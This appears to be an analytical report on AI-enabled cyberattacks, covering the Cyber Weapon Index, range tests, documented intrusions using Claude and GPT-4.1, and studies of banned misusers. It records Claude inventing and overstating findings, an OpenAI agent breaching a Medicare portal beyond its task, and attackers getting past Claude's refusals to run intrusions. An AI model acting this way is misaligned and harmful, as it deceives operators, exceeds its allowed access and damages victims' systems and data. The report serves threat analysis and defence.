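Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which the US contractor published in September. It is the average of two scores:

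Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research + kill chain attainment) / 2

For the vulnerability research score, a model looks for flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. It is tested on a small program with a flaw that the testers planted and on a large library in real use with a previously unknown flaw. For the kill chain score, the model attacks a corporate Windows network, once with a stolen employee login and once without. It earns points for each of seven stages it reaches, from reconnaissance to full administrative control. Booz Allen checked progress against the network's own records because a model's reports of success may be false.

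Claude Mythos scored 80 out of 100 in the first ranking of 18 models, followed by xAI's Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 38. Booz Allen reported that only Mythos could carry out the whole attack, although its table lists four models that reached the final objective. Sanabria inferred that a model probably has to take control of the network reliably, not just occasionally, to count as fully capable.

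The vulnerability results are harder to interpret. Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 have a vulnerability research score of zero. The genuine flaw revealed differences between models that a test using only planted flaws would have missed. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified it, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. One leading model examined the right component and declared it safe.

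By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, and three had reached full capability. Claude Opus 5 led, having gained full control of the network in every attempt. No model's attack score exceeded 86, however, so the scores are evidently not percentages of successful attempts. The highest attack score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70 in under two months. The model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor it.

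Some models in the October ranking refused to attack at all. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused where Booz Allen lacked special permission from the provider, though models that refuse attacks would still look for vulnerabilities. A low score can therefore mean either that a model is weak or that its safeguards worked. AISI avoids this ambiguity by testing with safeguards off, while Booz Allen's approach better shows what an ordinary customer could do.

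Despite its name, the index measures little of what makes software a weapon under most definitions. Its last stage is administrative control, at which point an intruder has not yet stolen or destroyed anything. Herr and Rosenzweig require a destructive payload, which no model had to write or deliver. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines a weapon by injury or damage, and Rid and McBurney define it by an aim to harm or threaten. A model taking over a test network on its owner's instructions involves neither. The index fits the US military's broad notion of a "cyber capability" and bears on Gupta and Reddie's "objective immediate capability", which includes the autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities. The index tests hacking skill, and a penetration tester could use the same ranking to choose an assistant.

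Booz Allen has an interest in the more alarming name because it sells cyber products, and its report urges the United States to speed up both AI-enabled attack and AI-enabled defence. The company also predicted that most models would be able to complete the whole attack within six months. About two months later, three of 30 models had done so.

### Reasons to discount the results

The networks in these tests have no active defenders. AISI said in April that because of this, and because its ranges did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, it could not be sure Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI's paper on the ranges, as quoted by a commenter in dgavey's Hacker News discussion *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, adds that security software was present but not configured to block anything. AISI recorded the alerts but did not count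 them in the main score, so an agent that set off many alerts could score as well as one that set off none.

Booz Allen describes its own network as "defended", but the logs and intrusion sensors it mentions were used to verify the scores, not to cut off an intruder's access as a security team would.

Isaac Evans, founder of the software security firm Semgrep, accepted that Mythos was "a real technical advance" but said governments had reacted more strongly than the evidence from the field justified (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). Early users interviewed by Axios found that people still had to direct the models and check their work (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). But both articles appeared in May, more than six months before the Zero Energy results, in which the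 models needed no human help.

How much the lack of defenders in a simulated range matters depends on how good real defenders are. In 2026, human teams from CISA tested two critical infrastructure organisations and gained control of the central Windows domain at both. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases cannot show how common such failures are, but a range without defenders would have been a fairly realistic model of the other organisation.

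### Reasons to think the tests understate the danger

AISI stopped each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

Scaffolding can matter even more. Booz Allen gave every model in its index a plain attacking computer, with no additional software to organise the work. It then connected a Claude Sonnet model to an attack harness, its term for scaffolding. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model rose from 15th place to match the leader. A ranking of bare models is therefore a poor guide to what attackers could achieve with them, and Booz Allen advises organisations to assess the whole system. It had not tested the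 Chinese and open-weight models with equally good scaffolding.

Tests of an agent working alone also leave out the help a human attacker could give. A person could choose an easier target, trick someone into revealing a password, or redirect an agent that gets stuck. The finding that early users still had to guide their models is therefore only partly reassuring, because criminals can guide them too.

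Sanabria suggested in September that a five-figure cost might discourage criminals. The Hacker News commenter, who is anonymous, roughly estimated that a full takeover of The Last Ones by Mythos Preview cost around $10,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the much harder range was $168. The Zero Energy results show that cost is no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who can get such a model without its safeguards.

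### Tests with defences switched on

AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but eight months later Zero Energy still had no security team.

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that defending networks with the company's "counter AI playbooks" cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in testing. Booz Allen released this figure together with a new security product, so it has an interest in a high number. It is also unclear whether the defences would work as well against an attacker who had studied them.

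Defences that cut an agent's success rate by 95% might still not be enough if attempts are cheap. If the rate fell from 100% to 5%, and each attempt cost $168, as on Zero Energy, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average. Those would cost $3,360, far less than a ransomware gang can demand. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the defenders notice the first failure and fix the weakness it used, later attempts become less likely to succeed, and the attacker may have to look for another victim.

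## Documented intrusions that used coding assistants

Nobody has as complete a view of a real intrusion as testers have on a cyber range, where they choose the target, log every command and count the failed attempts. The company that runs the model can read what the attacker asked for and what the model did, but it sees little of the victim's network. The victim sees its own losses but often cannot tell whether the intruder used AI.

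Four cases have enough published detail to separate what the model did from what people did. Anthropic described three of them from its own records of how people used Claude. The fourth was a breach of Mexican government agencies, which the startup Gambit Security described from files the attacker had left exposed. Anthropic calls the actors it has caught misusing AI "generative threat groups" (GTGs) and numbers them.

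### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

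The operators got past Claude's safeguards and ran groups of Claude Code agents inside scaffolding they had built. The scaffolding divided each attack into smaller tasks and tracked progress over several days. The hacking tools were mostly free programs that penetration testers use, and the operators' own programming went into connecting those programs to Claude.

In one example that Anthropic gives, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw in a target's systems, writing an exploit for it, using it to get in and looking around, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review. In another, extracting and sorting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. Once inside a network, Claude also collected credentials and tried them on other systems. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data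 to take.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's monitoring detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies, and found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate their losses, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the harm was.

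### Doubts about the evidence and the autonomy estimate

Many security specialists were unimpressed. CyberScoop reported that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that help other defenders check their systems for the same intruder. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the paper "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies seeking rules that favour them.

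Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic had said much the same about the tools. It claimed that a few people could now do the work of a whole team, and the use of familiar techniques does not contradict that.

More seriously, the document lacks the evidence that anyone outside Anthropic would need to check how the attack happened. Only Anthropic could see the conversations, and it benefits if people think its product is powerful. The document does include embarrassing details, such as the failure of Anthropic's safeguards and Claude's invented findings, so it is less likely to be pure marketing.

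Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the effort. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not define a unit of work. Measured by time, people's share in Anthropic's two examples was only about 3–5%, although they made all the important decisions about whether to go ahead. The estimate is compatible with a campaign in which people controlled the AI closely at a few points and otherwise left it alone.

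Some critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Toby Murray argued at the time, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, that even someone who thought AI-enabled hacking was "lame" would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. Tentler's objection now looks much weaker, because by mid-2026 RAND researchers had used simple instructions to get Claude Code to complete attacks that almost none of their human volunteers could finish.

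### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Unlike GTG-1002, the Mexican case is supported by evidence from outside the AI companies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly accessible records of the attack, including long conversations with Claude. Gambit could not identify the attacker but did not suspect a foreign government.

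The attacker began with the federal tax authority. Some later targets look opportunistic, because the attacker asked Claude where else government identities could be found. Claude therefore helped choose victims for a goal the attacker had set.

Claude initially refused to take part. About 40 minutes later, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the attacker was running code on a live government server. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* credits Claude with identifying 20 security flaws, which SOCRadar describes as already known. Up-to-date systems would have been much harder to breach, but the agencies had neglected to update software and change passwords, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*.

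The logs show the division of labour more precisely than Anthropic's percentages do. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five per prompt. By that measure, the attacker supervised Claude fairly closely. A separate program sent data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports on what the servers contained. The attacker then gave those reports to Claude.

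Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* quotes Gambit as saying that Claude resisted some requests throughout the campaign. Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to write certain tools. OpenAI told reporters that its models had refused the attacker's attempts to violate its policies. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only requests that looked harmful and not those that looked like ordinary administration, such as summarising a server's settings.

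### A failed attempt on a water utility

One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that part of the attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026, with no apparent interest in the pumps and valves. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the industrial ones. It identified the server as important without being told about such equipment, researched the product and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

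Claude also wrote a toolkit of about 17,000 lines for use after the break-in, and repaired it whenever something failed. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques but estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days or weeks. It cautioned that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype. Its restraint about the threat is more persuasive than its recommendation, in the same article, of industrial monitoring, which Dragos sells.

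According to SOCRadar, the utility resisted the attack because it had better patching, maintenance and password practices. The attacker got into the office network, but these defences made it hard to go further. The attacker took procurement records and suppliers' bids, which were far less sensitive than the material other agencies lost.

### Conflicting counts of victims and records

Accounts of the Mexican breach differ on some basic facts. In February, Paganini reported that the victims were ten government agencies and a financial institution, while coverage of Gambit's fuller April report lists nine public bodies. Early accounts describe a campaign of about a month, but later ones date it from late December to mid-February. Live Science attributes the breach to a small group of hackers, while Hackread and SOCRadar attribute it to one person.

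Headlines reported 195 million exposed identities, but Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure cannot be a count of living Mexicans. Tax records can also cover companies and people who have died, and the same taxpayer may appear more than once. SOCRadar and Hackread put the number of civil records, such as births and marriages, at about 220 million, whereas the passage that Live Science quotes has "295", presumably with a word missing.

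Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million* (2026) puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. If that included every tax and civil record, the average record would be about 360 bytes, or a few lines of text. That is possible for database entries but leaves almost no room for full documents.

Part of the confusion comes from mixing data the attacker copied with data the attacker could have copied. At the national electoral institute, SOCRadar lists about 13,800 voter card records as stolen and tens of millions as accessible. The institute told reporters it had found no breach. Jalisco's state government also denied that it had been breached, though SOCRadar lists records of 50,000 patients and 17,000 victims of domestic violence among the data taken there. An agency can miss a breach or have reasons to deny one, so the denials do not refute Gambit's account, but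 they leave much of the reported harm unconfirmed by the agencies involved.

Gambit had reason to want attention, since it disclosed the breach on the day it launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding. However, it later published a technical report with file fingerprints and server addresses, the kind of evidence that Beaumont had wanted from Anthropic. Dragos's analysis also supports the claim that AI did much of the technical work, but it is weaker evidence about how many records the victims lost, because Dragos worked on material from Gambit.

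The attacker built a service that produced fake tax certificates from live government data, which shows how the data could be used. In February, Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

### GTG-20006

In September 2026 Anthropic described a spying operation that it considered consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The operators chose each target themselves and were mainly interested in Ukraine and military drones.

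CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance.

The operators mostly got in by tricking people into granting access to their email accounts, or by using credentials they had already stolen. In North Africa, they used stolen credentials to get into a government technology authority, where they took over the central account server. They also used stolen administrator credentials at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, in order to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

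AI helped at every stage. It gathered information on targets, set up infrastructure for fraudulent emails, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had. People mainly stepped in to refine these automated workflows. Some scheduled jobs, which renewed stolen access and collected files from victims' cloud storage, ran without human involvement.

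Anthropic argues that this automatic rebuilding shifts the burden onto defenders. An attacker normally has to spend time and money replacing malware that a security company has learned to recognise. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their malware faster than defenders can respond, but it does not report how often the rebuilt malware escaped detection on victims' machines.

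The group is known to have taken email from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Whether any of this helped Russia on the battlefield is unknown.

Anthropic detected the operation on its own but does not explain how. Microsoft's separate findings on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, published earlier, in July 2026, support that part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise this time.

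### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The same September report describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic tracks these groups together as GTG-50014. They often had no particular victim in mind. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside, so any developer who had made this mistake could become a victim.

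Once they had a credential, operators gave Claude a broad goal, such as finding out what the credential gave access to or retrieving customer data. Claude explored the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated the process. According to Anthropic, the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. People still handled the extortion and the sale of stolen data.

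Some of the attacks were very fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, the attackers broke into a software provider and used its connections to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also obtained login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

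Other victims included a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say they copied all of them. At an energy company, the attackers said they could remotely control the current in customers' home car chargers. They are the only source for this claim, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate.

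The affiliates also stole victims' AI keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to an AI provider. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the victim paid for the AI use and appeared to be responsible for the attacks. The attackers would have looked like a legitimate customer to a provider that relies on identity checks.

One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, knowing the user, the skill and the target would not have been enough to tell legitimate security work from crime.

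### What the attacks had in common

| | GTG-1002 | Mexico | GTG-20006 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | People | The attacker, partly with Claude's suggestions | People | People set the goal, and exposed credentials often determined the victim |
| First way in | In the published example, a flaw that Claude found | Known flaws in outdated systems | Deception and stolen credentials | Mostly stolen or exposed credentials |
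| What people did | Approved key steps | Wrote one prompt for about every five commands | Directed intrusions and refined workflows | Set broad goals, sold data and extorted victims |
| What the model got wrong | Overstated and invented findings | Scripts that needed repairs, failed password guesses | No errors published | No errors published |
| Who discovered it | Anthropic | Gambit Security | Anthropic | Anthropic |
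| Known harm | A handful of intrusions, losses not published | Theft of government records, scale disputed | Theft of email, identity records and drone technology | Large data thefts and extortion |

Most of the victims had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without exceptional skill, and stolen passwords and outdated systems were enough for much of the damage. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. The report does, however, describe a lone activist who used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites, and a Chinese-speaking group whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

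After a break-in, someone had to explore an unfamiliar network, work out which passwords opened what and sort through the stolen files. This tedious work was often the bottleneck for these attackers, and it once limited how many victims a small group could handle. Tests of exploit writing are a poor measure of how much coding assistants help with it.

None of the four cases measures uplift directly, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. Anthropic says the campaigns would have required teams of skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for the Mexican attacker, who asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems. It is less clear for Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters, which were stealing data on a large scale before they had coding agents. For them, AI probably did more to increase the speed and number of attacks than to make new kinds of attack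 possible.

Scaffolding software let a general coding assistant run an attack for hours. In November 2025, Anthropic said GTG-1002 had built its own scaffolding. By September 2026, anyone could download free frameworks that reproduced much of it, so the need to build such software no longer keeps out less skilled attackers.

More autonomous attacks were not always more harmful. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. People also still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Autonomy mainly reduces the work each attempt takes, which makes it worthwhile to attack victims that were previously too small or too much trouble.

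Anthropic did not mention any errors by Claude in its accounts of GTG-20006 or the ShinyHunters affiliates. In 2025 it had treated false findings as an obstacle to autonomous attacks, so it would be useful to know whether newer models produce fewer of them or Anthropic left them out of these accounts.

Published success rates are also scarce. GTG-1002 got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets, and the activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42. The attackers and their targets were too different for these figures to show a trend, but both figures include failed attempts, which most accounts of cybercrime omit.

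Provider monitoring helped, but it often caught intrusions late. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 only after the group had broken into several organisations, and the published accounts of the Mexican case credit Gambit with the discovery. A provider can sometimes see an attack that its victims have missed and warn them, but not when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. Public knowledge of AI-assisted intrusions is therefore heavily skewed towards cases involving companies that monitor their users and publish what they find.

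### Why no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos appeared

In the cases covered by its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos-class models, which have additional safeguards. This is good news, but it has several possible explanations.

Restricting access to AI models very likely kept some attackers from using them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker's stated goal was to reach a pre-release Claude model. He or she tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

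Access restrictions explain less of the lack of reported cyberattacks using Fable. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), so attackers had almost three months to try it before the period covered by the report ended. The one case of illicit distillation shows that misuse was possible. Either the safeguards against cyberattacks worked or Anthropic missed some attacks.

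Fable's safeguards make the finding harder to interpret because they passed some risky requests to a weaker Claude model. If an attacker started on Fable and Anthropic recorded the attempt under the model that answered, the absence of recorded misuse on Fable would partly reflect how the company counted.

Detection is also limited, especially when stolen keys make an attacker look like a customer. The more capable model may do the same work in fewer steps, leaving less suspicious activity to find. Finding no misuse therefore does not prove that there was none, although these limits are not evidence that criminals secretly used Fable.

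Attackers may also not have needed stronger models. The ones they used, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, were already good enough to exploit stolen passwords and outdated software, which fits Sanabria's view that most criminals do not need the strongest models. If so, attackers have not yet tested the safeguards much, though that could change as organisations fix the weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

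Restricted access and safeguards probably both contributed, but Anthropic's published findings do not show how much each did. The number of cyberattack attempts blocked on each model would help separate their effects. Many blocked attempts on Fable would suggest that the safeguards were working, while very few would suggest that attackers had little interest or that detection was poor.

### The Medicare portal breach

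In all four cases, a person wanted to break into somebody else's computer. In June 2026, however, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, with no malicious user involved. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not informed until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

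Rid and McBurney's definition of a cyberweapon excludes the agent, as it excludes CrowdStrike's faulty update, because nobody aimed to do harm. The NATO centre's definition also excludes the agent, because nobody designed or applied it to cause damage. Gupta and Reddie's definition might include the agent if it could do sufficiently serious harm, because their capability test does not depend on anyone's purpose.

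An agent that breaks into a portal to finish an ordinary task does not meet the intent test, even if the agent can have intentions of its own. It can pursue a goal and enter a system as a means of reaching it, but the definitions require an aim to harm. If completing the task counted as hostile intent, the test would no longer distinguish an attack from an accident.

The intent test is therefore a reasonable way to decide what counts as a weapon, but the Medicare breach shows that it is a poor way to decide which AI systems need controls, because the portal was breached whether or not anyone had planned it. Preventing a repeat depends on limiting what agents can access, monitoring what they do and telling affected organisations promptly.

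Criminal law has a similar gap. Unauthorised access offences generally require that a person knew the access was unauthorised. If nobody knew what the agent was doing until afterwards, the case would fit better under rules on negligence, data protection or product safety.

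## Records of many misusers and trends in attacks

Companies tend to publish detailed accounts of unusual intrusions, so those cases are a poor guide to what most misusers do with a coding assistant. AI providers keep records of ordinary misusers, and security companies count break-ins at thousands of organisations. These records are a better guide to what is typical, although they cover only what somebody noticed.

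### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 broad tactics. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

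The total averages about 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 techniques, so an observation seems to be roughly one technique on one account, however often the user tried it. The data would include someone who asked Claude to write malware and never used it, so the total is not a count of attacks.

| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
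| Disguising malicious files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude as an ordinary coding assistant, to write software. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a breached network, so the best-known intrusions, such as GTG-1002's, are unlike most of the misuse Anthropic saw. Some of the other users may never have broken into anything, and others may have done so with tools that Anthropic could not observe.

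About 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code. The study has no count of legitimate users, so this figure does not show that Claude Code users are especially likely to be criminals. Accounts that used Claude Code may also have been easier to include, because a coding assistant that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a chatbot that answers questions.

Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chatbot, only the programming interface or only coding tools. This is slightly puzzling, because their risk score gives more points for programming interfaces and coding tools, which can automate actions. Either those extra points made little difference, or people who used only coding tools scored lower on something else. The comparison groups were also fairly small, since at most about 170 accounts had not used Claude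 Code. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the coding assistant is Anthropic's only dangerous product.

### A score for concern rather than success

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts. "Threat", worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. "Vulnerability", also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and which product was used, not flaws in the victim's software. "Impact", worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences.

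Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors instead, as Murray and colleagues do when they estimate expected damage. The difference matters most when one factor is zero. In this invented example, each signal runs from 0 to 1:

| Case | Intent | Model's help | Impact | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner makes a dangerous exploit by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A criminal builds malware but has no known victim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
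| All three signals are moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the first row, the average is (0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5, while the product is 0 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0. The product better predicts whether an attack is coming, because the beginner does not want to attack anyone. But a safety team would want to know that the model had produced the exploit. Guru and colleagues say they add the parts because multiplying would hide cases much like the first two from the people who should look at them.

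Because the score is a sum, it measures how concerning a case is and no longer estimates an attack's chance of success, as the researchers acknowledge. With Anthropic's weights, the beginner in the first row would score 0 + 31.5 + 18 = 49.5 points, slightly more than the study's average of 46.8. A harmless person can therefore outrank the typical banned user, which is acceptable in a list of accounts to investigate but would make no sense in a forecast of attacks.

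The score also does not measure uplift, although Guru and colleagues sometimes use the word. A skilled attacker who used Claude to save a few hours of typing could score higher than a novice who could not have started without it.

### Skill and breadth as weak predictors

Attackers' technical skill and the number of techniques they used were both weak predictors of the risk score, though security analysts often judge attackers by them. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was 0.27.

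The researchers conclude that people no longer need much skill to do dangerous things with AI. The trials with novices make this plausible, but the weak correlation between skill and risk is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Claude graded each user's skill from the prompts and tools, and grading errors would tend to weaken the correlation. The sample also included only people whose misuse was serious enough for a ban and recorded well enough to analyse. Skill might predict risk better among everyone who tries to misuse Claude, just as height predicts success in basketball better among all players than among professionals.

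The number of techniques is a more obviously flawed measure of risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out for the autonomy that its scaffolding gave Claude. MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of autonomy, so the list of techniques is the same whether a person performs them over a month or an agent does so overnight. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add such entries.

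Using Claude for work inside a victim's network was the best predictor of a high score. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, almost ten above the overall average. However, the researchers gave such activities the highest risk weight, so the scoring method probably explains part of this relationship.

### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues present this as evidence that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things more easily. They also say the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a share of a selected sample cannot show that.

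*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of 793 Claude misusers were rated high or critical, the top two tiers. Those figures appeared in Verizon's annual breach report, for which Anthropic had supplied eleven months of the same data. The increase was therefore mostly from low to medium.

Better detection could produce such an increase even if attackers had not changed. Suppose that in each half of the year, 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk people misuse the model. In the first half, the company catches and documents 200 of the low-risk users and 100 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of its sample is higher-risk. In the second half, it catches 200 low-risk users and 250 higher-risk ones, which raises the higher-risk share to 56%.

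The numbers in this example are invented, and they assume that the company became two and a half times as good at catching riskier users. That is a large improvement for six months, so better detection may well not explain the whole change. Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, but they also point to a change in what people asked for: looking up accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are evidence of a shift towards live attacks, but they are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

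The design of the score could also explain some of the rise. The score includes how much the model could help, so the same request can score higher when a better model is available. That part of the rise would reflect a real increase in capability, but it would not show that users had become more dangerous in any other way.

The study covers one provider and includes only attackers Anthropic noticed. Its 832 accounts could also belong to considerably fewer people, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated account registration and rotation on a large scale. The study is strong evidence of how the misusers Anthropic caught had used its models, but much weaker evidence of how many others there were.

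### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have reported

In its most relevant report on hacking, from October 2025, OpenAI found that banned users were "building AI into their existing workflows" (quoted in CyberScoop), mostly for familiar tasks such as writing malware and researching targets. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025). This agrees with Anthropic's data on what most misusers did, but an old technique can do more damage when attackers can use it against many more victims.

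OpenAI's 2026 reports have mostly been about deception. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February) covers scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October) are also about influence campaigns. OpenAI, like Anthropic, chose which cases to write about, so this focus is not good evidence that hacking with its models has declined. The attacker in the Mexican case, for example, used GPT-4.1 to process information from stolen servers.

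In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were moving from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. It had also found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but Google may have prevented this by finding the flaw and alerting the software's maker.

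Google inferred that an AI model was involved from the style of the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity rating. It did not have the conversation in which the model produced the exploit, and it didn't think the criminals had used its own Gemini model. The style is good circumstantial evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The exploit bypassed only a second login check, so the criminals still needed a valid password.

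Google found that attackers mostly used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, but there were exceptions. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, which would have been impractical by hand. Google also saw a suspected Chinese group use AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform.

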